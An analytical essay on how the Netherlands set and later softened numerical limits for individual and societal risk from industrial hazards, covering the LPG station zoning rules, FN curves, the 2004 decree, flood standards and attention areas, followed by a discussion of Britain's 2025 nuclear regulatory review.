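In 1978 a tank car exploded at a filling station. Nobody was hurt, but the accident showed that too many people could be living and working near such stations, just as oil companies were promoting LPG as a motor fuel. Without waiting for a law, the chief inspector for the environment told his inspectors to refuse a permit unless the surroundings met the conditions below. Ale calls this the first explicit zoning measure around a hazardous activity.

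| Distance from tank or filling point | Houses allowed | People allowed in offices |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | none | none |
| 25–50 m | 2 | 10 |
| 50–100 m | 8 | 30 |
| 100–150 m | 15 | 60 |
| Over 150 m | no limit | no limit |

These rules limit how many people an explosion could kill, and they allow more people where the heat and blast would be weaker. They contain no probabilities, but the inspector had still decided what risk was tolerable, since a family in one of the two houses 30 metres from a tank could die.

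The chemical industry then wanted to use LPG as a raw material, which would have meant moving much more of it around the country. The government appointed a committee to develop a policy, and research began on every stage from import to final use. The committee concluded that the country was too small for a policy under which no accident could harm the public. It decided that there must be a level of risk below which further reduction was neither desirable nor economical, and that level then had to be set.

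TNO began its study of liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) in 1978 and published it in 1983. It combined records of past accidents with systematic searches for possible failures. From these it calculated the average number of deaths to expect, the chance that a person at a particular place would be killed, and the chance that an accident would kill a given number of people. TNO did not address whether the risks were socially acceptable, on the grounds that a technical study did not cover the economic and environmental questions that politicians also had to weigh.

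This division of labour was honest, but it left the committee's reasoning incomplete. Lack of space explains why some risk must remain if the country uses a lot of LPG, but not why the country should use so much, or why people living beside filling stations should bear the danger so that motorists can have another fuel.

The government later set safety rules for the stations in a decree, published in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 1988). The decree phased in some of the requirements for stations set up before 1985, depending on when inspectors had last tested their LPG equipment. Neighbours of these older stations could therefore have to wait longer for the same protection.

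### The 1989 policy paper

The environment ministry introduced its risk approach in its programme for 1986 to 1990. The full version was *Omgaan met risico's*, a paper known in English as *Premises for Risk Management*. The government sent it to Parliament in 1989 as an appendix to the National Environment Plan, according to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Not all risk are equal* (1995). The Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, credited the paper with bringing environmental risk to the centre of attention.

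The main aim was equal protection. Under the policy, nobody should in principle face a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million from an activity that releases radiation or toxic substances or could cause a major accident. *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (2003), a review by RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, explains that this limit stops society from shifting the dangers of its activities onto particular groups, such as people who live near chemical works or are unusually sensitive to pollution.

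The government wanted a single measure for very different hazards, and it got one mainly by counting deaths. Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues (1997) report in *Risk assessment in the Netherlands* that the policy deliberately left out injuries and financial damage. A gas release that blinded a hundred people but killed no one would not appear on an FN curve. The policy also set numerical goals for ecosystems, noise and smell, but these had little effect in practice.

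It is hard to establish who was consulted. Ben Ale was involved in developing the policy from its early stages, and his 2005 account mentions the chief inspector, the LPG committee, the Rijnmond authority and the environment ministry. He says local authorities and industry had asked for guidance on how much risk was acceptable, but does not mention residents taking part. In *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023), Ale names none of the people involved, because there were too many to list and he thought naming only a few would be unfair to the rest.

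Critics objected to what the ministry was measuring. Two years before the paper reached Parliament, Schot and Stallen had reported to the education and science ministry that the public's idea of risk involved more than probability multiplied by consequences.

The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) took this objection further. It argued that the official responsible for managing a risk should help choose which of its features to count, rather than leave that choice to the analyst, and should represent the preferences of the parties involved. This is reasonable, although it relies on an official to know what a plant's neighbours want.

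### Where 1 in a million came from

Ale traces the individual limit to the sea dikes. In 1953 a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the south-west of the country. A government commission, the Delta Committee, proposed dikes so high that the sea would reach the top only once in 10,000 years, and Parliament made this law. Ale reasons that the chance of a dike collapsing is a tenth of the chance of the sea reaching its top, and that a resident's chance of drowning is a tenth of that, or 1 in a million per year.

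He also writes that 1 in a million was about 1% of the risk of dying on the roads in the mid-1980s. A third, often repeated explanation is based on the death rate between the ages of about 10 and 14, when it is lowest. That rate is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and 1% of it is again 1 in a million.

The third account's arithmetic is right, and its death rate is plausible, since HSE's British figure for girls aged 5 to 14 was 115 in a million. But Ale does not mention children when he explains the limit. The children's death rate may therefore have been a way to show how small the limit was, rather than the officials' starting point.

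| Starting point | Calculation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sea dikes, according to Ale | 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 in a million |
| Sea dikes, according to Buschmann in 1972 | 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Road deaths in the mid-1980s | about 1/10,000 × 1/100 | about 1 in a million |
| Deaths at ages 10 to 14 | about 1/10,000 × 1/100 | about 1 in a million |

The second row is a reason to treat the first with caution. Buschmann, a chemical specialist at the social affairs ministry, used the same dike standard but assumed that a flood would kill one resident in a thousand. His figure was ten times lower, and he considered it negligible.

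Parliament had voted for a dike height, and others later calculated the risk of death from it. The Delta Committee's standards came largely from weighing the cost of higher dikes against flood damage, and Jonkman and colleagues write that loss of life had not been considered separately. The dike law is therefore hard to read as a decision about how much risk of death the Dutch would tolerate. Dikes are also a poor precedent for a chemical works, just as the Thames Barrier was for a reactor.

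The other two accounts depend on the choice of 1%, and nobody has shown why the share should be 1% and not 3% or 0.1%. An addition of 1% to the risk of the safest age group is certainly small. TU Delft calculate that exposure to a risk of 1 in a million every year would shorten an average life by about a day. Tying the limit to road deaths is also odd, because more careless driving in the Netherlands would have produced a looser limit.

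People were also citing the figure before anyone derived it for Dutch industry. *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands* describes a 1975 lecture in which an engineer named Van Trier called 1 in a million a year a generally accepted criterion for voluntary risks and said he wanted 1 in a billion for imposed risks. In the United States, the Food Safety Council proposed 1 in a million as a negligible risk over a whole lifetime, which is about 70 times stricter than the same figure per year. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the number was largely symbolic. When people attach the same round number to such different things, they are more likely to have chosen it because they liked it than because several independent arguments led to it.

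Even so, a limit of 1 in a million is low enough to give people near a plant real protection, and planners can often meet it for new housing by leaving some distance between the homes and the plant. RIVM judged in 2003 that the policy of equal protection had worked well for many risks.

The limits worked less well where houses had already been built. The government set a looser limit for some existing situations than for new ones, at 1 in 100,000 a year. According to TU Delft's later summary of the criteria, this value applies to existing small offices and similar buildings, though authorities should still aim for 1 in a million there. Homes and schools get the stricter limit. RIVM still found at least 37,000 people living with a risk above 1 in a million, including 14,000 near LPG stations and 19,000 near airports. LPG stations had prompted the first zoning rules more than twenty years earlier.

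### The line for large accidents

To draw the limit line for societal risk, officials needed a point and a slope. Ale says they found the point by combining the interim rules for LPG stations with the individual risk limit they had already chosen. The point was a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident killing 10 people.

He does not show the arithmetic, and the two limits are not automatically consistent. If ten neighbours always died together and each was at the individual limit, the accident could happen only once in a million years. The chosen point allows it ten times as often. That still meets the individual limit if each person within reach has about a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the accident, which is plausible for a toxic gas, since it harms mainly the people downwind, but less so for a family 30 metres from an exploding tank.

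Ale writes that officials wanted the slope to reflect the apparent public aversion to large disasters, so they looked for one steeper than −1. Values in the technical literature ranged from −1.2 to −2, and they chose −2, the steepest. The limit therefore has the form F = C / N². The chosen point sets C at 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 10², or 1 in 1,000, so the limit for one establishment is F = 10⁻³ / N² per year. The middle column shows what a slope of −1 through the same point would have allowed.

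| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch limit, slope −2 | Slope −1 through the same point | Dutch "negligible" level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

A plant can be well within the individual limit and still exceed this one. Suppose a chlorine works has one possible major accident, a gas release that engineers expect 5 times in a million years. Eight housing estates of 100 people each surround the works, and the wind is equally likely to carry the gas over any one of them. The gas would kill half the residents of the estate it reached.

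Each resident's individual risk is 5 in a million × 1/8 × 1/2, or about 1 in 3.2 million a year, which is less than a third of the limit. But every release kills 50 people whichever way the wind blows, so the plant's FN curve is flat at 5 in a million up to 50 deaths. The limit at 50 deaths is 10⁻³ / 50², or 0.4 in a million, so the plant's frequency is more than 12 times the limit.

The operator could comply by making releases that much rarer, or the council could have kept the estates smaller. With 28 people in each estate, a release would kill 14, and the plant would be just within the limit.

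### Why the square?

Because of the square, the limit allows fewer deaths on average from larger accidents. A plant exactly on the line with only one possible accident would cause an average of 100 deaths per million years if the accident killed 10 people, but only 1 if it killed 1,000. The policy therefore gives each death in the larger accident a hundred times as much weight.

A disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes, which justifies some extra weight, but a weight of a hundred needs a separate justification. Ale gives no reason for preferring a slope of −2. A slope of −1.2, which was also in the literature, would have made the limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths about 40 times looser.

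Dutch engineers later showed that the societal-risk line could be derived from a limit on the national total of industrial risk. A formula from TU Delft reproduces the line if the country has 1,000 plants and the factor for voluntariness and benefit is 0.03. For individual risk, however, the same engineers set that factor at 0.01 for a factory, which would make the societal line nine times stricter. The formula helps show what the line implies nationally, but it can't justify the line if its users have to choose the factor that reproduces it.

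The government did not apply the square to floods, although they threaten far more people. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on both policies, notes that the cost-benefit studies for Dutch dikes treat a thousand deaths as a thousand times as bad as one. Perhaps people feel differently about a company that causes a disaster than about a dike that fails to prevent one. If so, the reason for the square would be blame rather than the number of dead, and the limit would need a different defence.

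Jongejan also objects to using the same societal limit everywhere. He argues that equity entitles every resident to similar protection, which the individual limit provides. How much the country should spend on preventing large accidents is, in his view, a question of efficiency, and the answer should depend on what prevention costs in each case. Jonkman and colleagues support this point by noting that officials developed the societal limit for LPG stations and later applied it to all major-hazard sites, although reducing risk can cost far more at one kind of site than at another.

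Jongejan acknowledges that his conclusions rest on an ethic that considers only outcomes. A uniform limit has advantages that such an ethic can miss, since a company can't escape it by arguing that its plant is unusually expensive to make safe. But because the limit applies to every plant, it is important to set it correctly, and its origin in filling stations is a weak reason to apply it to a refinery.

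### The negligible levels

Officials also set a lower boundary for each kind of risk, at 1% of the limit. For individual risk, this was 1 in 100 million a year. By Ale's figures, a Dutch person's chance of being killed by a falling aircraft is twice that.

The negligible level was a target as well as a stopping point for regulators. According to Beroggi and colleagues, risks between the limit and the negligible level had to come down to the negligible level within one generation. They connect this requirement with the principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), but the two conflict. If reducing a risk a hundredfold would be absurdly expensive, the reduction is not reasonably achievable, yet the policy still required it within a generation.

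The authorities later abandoned the negligible levels for industrial accidents, probably for practical reasons. In 2003 thousands of people near LPG stations still faced risks above the maximum, so a target a hundred times lower was out of reach there. Engineers also could not check whether a plant met the negligible level for societal risk. For an accident killing 1,000 people, that level was once in 100 billion years, but different teams analysing the same plant could produce results that differed by orders of magnitude.

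The word "negligible" was also a problem, because an official who uses it has decided for residents that the risk should not concern them. Without a fixed floor, authorities could still ask for a cheap improvement to a plant whose calculated risk was already tiny, but residents lost the promise that their risk would fall to a stated level by a stated time.

### Did Parliament consent for the neighbours?

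The Dutch limits have a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than the British ones in one respect, because the government presented them to parliament as policy. RIVM calls the choice of permitted risk above all a political matter. Dutch members of parliament were also unusually well prepared, because they had already debated the height of the dikes in terms of probability. They did so again when the government replaced a planned dam across the Oosterschelde estuary with a movable barrier that had to give the same protection.

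Parliament received the limits in an appendix to a plan for the whole environment. A member could support the plan for the sake of cleaner rivers without a view on whether the societal limit should fall with the number of deaths, N, or with its square. The individual limit had no legal force of its own until a 2004 decree, which followed a fireworks explosion that killed 22 people in Enschede in 2000. The societal limit became a value that authorities may exceed if they give reasons.

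Even if Parliament had voted carefully on each number, representatives of the whole country would have been deciding, and most of them did not live near a tank. People who lived near one had long had the right to object to individual plants. After a gunpowder barge exploded in Leiden in 1807 and killed 150 people, Napoleon decreed that industrial premises needed a permit and that the authorities must record and address the objections of future neighbours. A resident who objects to a permit can argue that the plant breaks the limit, but by then it is too late to contest the limit itself.

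Workers were more directly involved in that argument. In 1992, a Dutch board on occupational health that included delegates of employers and employees considered limits for cancer-causing substances. The employees' side wanted workers to have the same 1 in a million limit as the public, while the employers' side wanted 1 in 10,000. The board recommended 1 in a million as a target and 1 in 10,000 as the level that no exposure should exceed. The employers got the binding limit they wanted, but both sides' positions were public.

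Neighbours' lack of consent to a limit matters less when the limit protects them. Someone moving into a new house gets an assurance, which they would not otherwise have had, that their risk is at most 1 in a million, and is unlikely to complain that nobody asked them first. The lack of consent is more serious for people the government gave less protection, such as those already living beside an LPG station when the rules came in. Having been promised equal protection, they had good reason to ask why they were in the most danger and had to wait longest.

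## The Dutch societal-risk criterion after 1989: from limit to duty of justification

In 2004 the Dutch government made the limit on individual risk, 1 in a million a year, legally binding, but turned the limit on societal risk into an orientation value, which a local authority must take into account but may exceed if it gives reasons. Since January 2024 councils have worked mainly with maps of the areas an accident could reach.

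| Year | Individual risk | Societal risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | National policy: at most 1 in a million a year | National policy: at most 10⁻³ / N² a year for each plant |
| 2004 | Legal limit for most homes, schools and hospitals | Orientation value, with a duty to justify decisions |
| 2024 | Legal limit kept | Attention areas, with a duty to take societal risk into account |

### The Health Council's alternative

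The 1989 policy applied the same limit to the same harm, whatever caused it. The Health Council of the Netherlands set up a committee in 1991 to examine this approach, and in 1996 the committee proposed "equal treatment for equal cases" instead. It argued that a fixed limit makes it formally impossible to consider an activity's benefits. Two plants could have the same FN curve even if one made a vital medicine and the other made something the country could easily import. The committee expected that considering such differences would make some standards stricter and others looser.

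The committee wanted a transparent procedure for deciding whether a risk was tolerable. The authority and its analysts would first agree on what to study. The analysts would then draw up a "risk profile" that scored the activity on features such as lost life expectancy, nuisance and damage to nature, and showed who benefited and who bore the danger. Finally, the authority would make its decision and make its criteria clear.

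People with a say in the decision could ask for more analysis along the way. The committee thought this mattered because a government can frame a question too narrowly. When the government considered expanding Amsterdam's airport, environmental groups wanted to discuss air traffic itself. That was never seriously discussed, which left some of them dissatisfied with the whole process.

The committee was content to keep strict numerical standards for routine problems, but it objected to relying on them for large projects where people disagree about whether the activity is worth having at all.

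A risk profile gives a fuller picture than a single number, but it gives whoever presents it more ways to influence the result. The committee itself described an experiment in which people chose a route for a high-voltage power line. They were more willing to choose an expensive route that exposed fewer people when researchers stated the extra cost per person rather than the total construction cost. A numerical limit is cruder, but nearby residents can use it to show that an authority has broken its own rule.

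Government policy later moved towards the committee's position on societal risk and away from it on individual risk. That split is defensible because equity supports a minimum level of protection for everyone, but not any particular slope on an FN graph.

### Enschede and the 2004 decree

The Netherlands had had national risk limits for eleven years when the fireworks store in Enschede exploded on 13 May 2000, but people were amazed and outraged, Jongejan writes, to learn that such a hazardous site stood in a densely populated area. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum (Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van de Wet milieubeheer*), the government announced in March 2001 that authorities would have to report hazardous sites to a central public register.

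The explosion also led the government to rewrite its external-safety policy. Flameling's master's thesis, *Verantwoording van het groepsrisico* (2010), describes the 2004 decree, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), as the first legislation based on the new policy. The decree covers major chemical sites, designated railway yards, LPG filling stations and large stores of dangerous goods, but not sites used wholly or mainly for fireworks, which had their own decree.

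Under the 2004 decree, an authority may not license a new plant that would expose "vulnerable" buildings to an individual risk above 1 in a million a year. It also may not allow new vulnerable buildings where the risk is higher. It can, however, accept a risk of 1 in 100,000 for these buildings for up to three years if it has arranged for the risk to fall within that time. Vulnerable buildings include schools, hospitals, large offices and most houses.

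The figure of 1 in a million is only a guideline for "less vulnerable" places, which include smaller offices, swimming pools, playgrounds and houses built no more densely than two per hectare. A family in an isolated farmhouse therefore has weaker legal protection than a family on a housing estate, although an explosion is just as dangerous to them. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to avoid many deaths at once, but it fits badly with an individual limit that the government introduced to give everyone equal protection.

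In its national environmental plan of 2001, the government had already decided against a similar legal limit for societal risk. Ministerie van VROM's *Vierde Nationaal Milieubeleidsplan* (2006), a letter from the environment ministry to Parliament about carrying out that plan, explains why. The ministry wanted authorities to weigh safety openly against housing, the economy and the environment. It thought local authorities were best placed to do this, and that a shortage of land or strong economic interests could justify different decisions in two places with the same societal risk.

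### What an authority has to show

The decree calls the new obligation *verantwoording*, which means both justifying a decision and accounting for it. When an authority licenses a plant or approves building near one, it must state how many people are present in the area an accident could affect. It must also state the plant's societal risk, compare it with the orientation value, and say how much a change to the plant would add to that risk.

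The authority then has to explain what it could do to reduce the risk and which measures it intends to take. It must consider whether people could get themselves to safety and whether the emergency services could cope. The duty also applies when the risk rises but stays below the orientation value, so a council can't avoid explaining itself by keeping the risk just under that value.

The regional fire brigade has a right to advise, and the authority consults neighbouring municipalities where relevant. Ministerie van VROM acknowledged that planners start with how likely a disaster is, whereas fire brigades ask whether they could handle it. The standard calculation counts only deaths among residents, but fire brigades also need to know about the injured, workers and passers-by.

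In a municipality, the mayor and aldermen usually make the decision and account for it to the elected council. The ministry's list of parties the authority had to consult on it did not include the plant's neighbours. They could still object through ordinary planning and licensing procedures, and a court could examine the authority's reasons. In October 2005 the district court in Maastricht held that an authority must say specifically how it will carry out its safety measures and how they will affect societal risk.

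The government also applied this approach to transport. In a circular in Staatscourant (2004), its official journal, it told authorities to deal with excessive or rising societal risk along transport routes much as the decree required for plants. A decree in Staatsblad (2013) defined societal risk per kilometre of road, railway or waterway.

### How authorities used the orientation value

National officials found that local officials often treated the orientation value as an absolute limit. A 2003 progress report had already noted this, and in 2006 the ministry repeated that it wanted a broader judgement. It paid for training and published draft guidance because a small municipality could not easily combine planning, risk calculation and disaster response on its own.

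The opposite mistake was to assume that a risk below the orientation value needed no further justification. Suddle (2012), in *The transport of dangerous goods on infrastructure in The Netherlands*, observed that meeting the norm tends to end discussion in the Netherlands, whereas in Britain the ALARP duty still applies below the limit. Both mistakes are understandable, since checking a number takes a busy official much less time than writing a defensible explanation.

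Gemeente Oude IJsselstreek (2009) noted in a memo on its safety policy that a municipality could set stricter goals once it met the legal minimum. But Jongejan found that plant owners and local governments had both become reluctant to reduce risk further than the law required. An owner who makes a plant safer gains little if the council responds by allowing houses closer to it, and a council that widens a safety zone loses building land.

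His example is a 2005 agreement between the government and the LPG industry. The companies agreed to put a heat-resistant coating on their tanker lorries, which made an explosion less likely and allowed homes to be built closer to filling stations. A council could then keep the extra safety by leaving the land empty, or give up some of it by building there.

Societal risk around chemical sites seems to have fallen. Ministerie van VROM's *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen* ("Societal risk from chemicals sharply reduced") studied major-hazard sites partly to encourage authorities to justify their decisions. However, a fall in risk would not by itself show that the duty of justification worked, because companies and the state were reducing some dangers in other ways. For example, the government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million to relocate its chlorine production, which ended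 regular chlorine transport by rail in 2006.

### Building beside the railway

The softer criterion matters most along railways, because the individual limit protects only a narrow strip there. According to Suddle, the 1-in-a-million contour hardly ever extends more than 30 metres from the centre of the track. The contour depends mainly on fires from leaking liquid, which rarely spread further. But if a tank of liquefied gas explodes, the fireball may be more than 300 metres across. A block of flats 80 metres from the track can therefore meet the individual limit and still be inside the fireball.

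For transport, the orientation value is 10⁻² / N² a year for each kilometre of route, where N is the number of deaths. Suppose engineers expect a gas explosion on one kilometre of railway twice in 10 million years, and it would kill 100 people. The orientation value for 100 deaths is 1 in a million a year, so the risk is a fifth of the orientation value. The council is then asked to approve flats that would raise the death toll to 300. The orientation value would fall to about 1 in 9 million, and the risk would be nearly twice that, although an explosion would be no more likely. Under a legal limit, the council would have to refuse the flats or get the trains made safer. Under the duty of justification, it can approve them if it explains why.

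Suddle reported 40 to 50 places where transport risk already exceeded the orientation value, including railway hubs where national planning policy called for denser building. The risk could also rise without a council decision. For example, rail transport of flammable gas roughly doubled between 2003 and 2004.

Suddle wanted to replace the general norm with an ALARP test for each project. He also proposed accepting the existing risk at these places, arguing that there had apparently once been consensus about it. Like the claim that society tolerated Canvey Island, this is weak evidence of consent, since a station district can grow for decades without anyone asking its residents about the risk of exploding gas tanks.

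### The case for flexibility

The best argument for letting authorities exceed the orientation value is that safety costs much more in some places than in others. Suppose a refinery would have to spend €50 million to meet a uniform societal limit and would prevent an average of one death, while the same money would prevent five at filling stations. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would spend it on the filling stations. This is why Jongejan objects to a uniform limit.

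He also suggests that the line was made uniform for political reasons. A former senior official told him that politicians thought it unfeasible to set a looser criterion for other plants than for LPG stations.

However, Jongejan's argument for flexible criteria does not necessarily support letting local authorities decide. He says societal-risk criteria are needed because a disaster distresses many people besides the company and its neighbours. If so, people across the country have an interest in whether Dordrecht builds beside a railway, but only people in Dordrecht elect its council. He acknowledges that local officials' interests may differ from society's.

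Dordrecht shows that this can work in either direction. Large volumes of dangerous goods from the port of Rotterdam pass through it, and the municipality bears the building restrictions without benefiting directly from the trade. It wanted the carriers to pay for safer transport so that it could build houses near the line. Jongejan proposed a national cost-benefit analysis to test whether those who gained from a change could compensate those who lost. This would at least have counted the costs and benefits on both sides.

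In 2006 the government said it would not intervene in local plans to judge whether a societal risk was acceptable. It is therefore hard to claim that the duty of justification simply returned a value judgement to the people affected. Existing residents can vote against a council that accepts too much risk, but future residents of new flats usually can't, because they haven't moved in yet. A council that needs homes and has little land has a strong incentive to accept its own justification for the risk. An absolute limit would have protected future residents better.

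The flexible criterion is easier to defend when refusing a plan would cause large and certain harm. For example, a city with a severe housing shortage might reasonably accept a very small chance of a disaster near its station. To justify this well, the city would have to explain who gets the homes, who faces the danger and why it can't build elsewhere. The courts can require an authority to give these reasons, but they are less well placed to rule that the homes are not worth the risk.

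### Flood defence

While officials refined the rules for chemical plants, they had no comparable rule for floods. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Dutch dikes, and risk hikes* (2004) judged the risk of death from flooding to be much greater than all known external-safety risks combined. About half of the country's main flood defences met their legal standards, 15% did not, and there was too little information to assess the rest. The law set the water levels that dikes had to withstand, but flood policy did not directly consider the chance of many people dying at once.

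Jonkman and colleagues later estimated this chance for each dike ring, an area enclosed by a continuous line of defences or high ground. They began with the number of inhabitants and estimated how many would be in the flooded part, how many could leave in time and how many of the others would die. They put the death rate at 0.5% along rivers and 1% along the coast, where floods arrive with less warning. They then assumed that larger death tolls become steadily less likely, according to the formula

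P(N or more deaths) = P(flood) × e^(−N/μ)

where μ is the average number of deaths if the area floods. For South Holland, they estimated a flood chance of 1 in 10,000 a year and an average of 1,566 deaths. The formula gives a chance of about 1 in 19,000 a year that a flood there would kill at least 1,000 people. The orientation value for a chemical plant that could kill 1,000 people is 1 in a billion.

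Far more people live in a dike ring than around a plant, so applying the same line to both would be unreasonable. But no plausible adjustment for population would close a gap of more than fifty-thousandfold.

Floods also make it harder to decide which area a societal limit should cover. In 1953 the sea broke through at about 140 places in roughly ten of today's dike rings. If each ring has its own limit, every ring could meet its limit and a single storm could still flood several at once. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy*, a longer paper on the same estimates, found that such simultaneous flooding could significantly increase the national risk.

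According to that paper, the government could use the criteria only to set priorities, treat them as reference values that it might exceed with good reason, or make them legal limits. The paper also pointed out that residents can go to court if a council breaks the external-safety decree on industrial hazards, but can't successfully challenge the central government if it misses a dike standard for budgetary reasons. The state provides flood protection itself, so a legal limit would mainly express how much protection it intends to pay for.

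Since January 2017 the law has set standards for the chance of flooding along each stretch of the main defences. The government based them partly on individual risk, so that by 2050 nobody behind these defences should face a chance of drowning above 1 in 100,000 a year. It set stricter standards where a flood could kill large groups of people or do very great economic damage. Societal risk helped determine how strong some dikes must be, but the law contains no FN line for floods.

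The individual level is ten times looser than the limit for homes near a chemical plant. In 2008 an official committee had proposed 1 in a million, taking evacuation into account. One can reasonably defend the looser figure because a dike reduces a danger that already exists. Still, someone living behind a dike may care more about the size of the risk than about who caused it.

### Attention areas since 2024

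The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, changed the starting point for industrial and transport risks. Rules under the Act define "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic gas clouds, which are zones where an accident could endanger even people indoors without extra precautions. The size of an attention area depends mainly on how far the heat, blast or gas could reach, whereas an FN curve also depends on how often engineers expect accidents.

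When a council plans buildings in an attention area, it must still take into account the chance of an accident killing ten or more people. But it no longer has to calculate an FN curve and compare it with an orientation value. It can keep buildings out of the area, arrange for safety measures at the source or make new buildings more resistant, for example with fire-resistant walls. The binding limit of 1 in a million for individual risk remains.

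This change brings planning closer to how fire brigades think and to the 1978 rules that limited the number of houses at each distance from an LPG tank. It also relies on better evidence, since engineers can usually estimate the size of a fireball better than the frequency of an explosion that has hardly ever happened. A council member who doesn't understand 10⁻³ / N² can see on a map that a fire could reach a proposed school.

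But a map of possible effects can't show whether an explosion is expected once in ten thousand years or once in ten million, and a council should treat those cases differently. It also gives residents no national figure for societal risk to cite against a plan. They can ask why the council wants to build in an attention area, and the council must have an answer, but each council largely decides for itself how many possible deaths are too many.

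## The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025: who should define tolerable risk in Britain

In November 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton 2025) recommended that government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. HSE and its nuclear successor, ONR, had set Britain's figures for nearly four decades. The recommendation was one of 47 from a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to make civil and military nuclear projects faster and cheaper without any loss of safety. A year after the review, ministers do not appear to have published a definition, and the only new figures are ones that ONR drafted.

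### ALARP as a ratchet

Fingleton argued that operators and inspectors pay too much attention to the words "as low as" in ALARP and too little to "reasonably practicable". He thought ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, with ever lower radiation doses required for negligible benefit. For example, when the designers of one reactor add a safety feature, inspectors may come to regard it as good practice and expect it in the next design, although the danger has not grown. Regulators also tightened their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the harm from radiation had not changed significantly.

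Fingleton's main example was the dose to someone living near a nuclear site. ONR's inspectors stop asking for improvements when that dose is below 0.02 mSv a year. The figure is HSE's broadly acceptable boundary of 1 in a million a year, converted into a dose at HSE's rate of 5 in 100,000 per millisievert. He called the figure overly conservative. People in Britain receive an average of 2.7 mSv a year from all sources, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

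By those comparisons, 0.02 mSv is a small dose, as one would expect of a risk of 1 in a million. But this does not mean that neighbours should tolerate more, because nobody imposes natural radiation on them and transatlantic passengers benefit from the flight that exposes them. Fingleton also noted that international experts recommend planning for no more than 0.3 mSv from a single source. That comparison is better because it concerns the same hazard, but 0.3 mSv is a ceiling below which operators must still try to reduce doses, whereas ONR's 0.02 mSv is the level at which inspectors stop pressing them to do so.

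Most of the taskforce's other evidence came from particular projects. Hitachi-GE, a reactor company, submitted a design that placed the pool for used fuel on an upper deck, as is normal for that type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B, which has a different design. One alternative, a ramp, needed a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

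Hitachi-GE also added filters to two ventilation systems, an expensive change that Fingleton said reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. For a member of the public, that is 0.0001 mSv a year, or about a 1 in 200 million chance of fatal cancer. Even if 100,000 people each avoided that dose for 60 years, the filters would prevent an average of 0.03 deaths. The benefit would be about £80,000, using the value of preventing a death in HSE's explosion example, doubled for cancer. Existing law would probably have allowed Hitachi-GE to refuse filters costing more than ten times that.

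Companies often accept an extra safeguard because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue about earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months. Much of the waste may therefore come from companies and inspectors applying the law too cautiously, and a new definition of tolerable risk would not necessarily change that. It is hard to judge how common such cases are, because the taskforce did not cite the evidence behind them, partly so that people would speak openly.

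### From gross disproportion to proportionality

Fingleton also recommended replacing the gross disproportion test from the Edwards case with a proportionality test, set out in regulations under section 50 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. An operator would consider the nature and likelihood of the hazard, how many people it could hurt and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of a safety measure. The operator would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity".

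Fingleton relied partly on a remark in Baker v Quantum, a 2011 Supreme Court case in which textile workers had sued over hearing damage from factory noise. Lord Mance said that "gross disproportion" was "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording", which requires an employer only to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton acknowledged that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. The case was about the Factories Act 1961, and the judges did not need to decide how much a reactor operator should spend to prevent a disaster. The disagreement is a good reason to clarify the law, but it doesn't show that the weaker test is right.

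According to Fingleton, nuclear operators may in practice have to spend up to ten times the benefit of a safety measure when a plant is at the upper risk limit, but only as much as the benefit at the lower boundary. For a measure that would prevent harm worth £1 million, the operator might have to pay £10 million at the upper limit and £1 million at the lower boundary. Under a test of simple proportionality, the £10 million could fall to £1 million, while the amount at the lower boundary would stay the same.

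The change would therefore have the least effect at very low doses, where Fingleton found the clearest waste, and could remove the most protection from people who face the highest risks. Ministers could avoid this by writing regulations that still give more weight to higher risks. Fingleton's list of factors would allow that, but he did not say how much more weight higher risks should get.

### The expert panel

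On 26 November 2025 Starmer issued a "strategic steer" to the nuclear sector, accepting all the recommendations in principle. Alongside it, the government published nine principles for applying ALARP and the equivalent environmental rule, according to *Unlocking the future*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Under these principles, for example, companies should not create special nuclear arrangements for scaffolding if the safety case already covers the nuclear risks.

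Ministers gave their full response in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026). They promised to take responsibility for defining tolerable risk, and passed the work to an independent expert panel due to report by June. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and of British regulators in other fields, such as medicine. It would also consider whether R2P2 adequately balances the risks of nuclear technology against the benefits, and whether ONR should derive its targets from R2P2 at all.

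Ministers also asked the panel about Fingleton's proposal for a ministerial direction requiring ONR to treat any broadly acceptable risk as already ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to. This could matter more than any of the targets. The operator's statutory duty would not change, but ONR would rarely enforce it for risks below the broadly acceptable boundary, even when a measure to reduce them was cheap.

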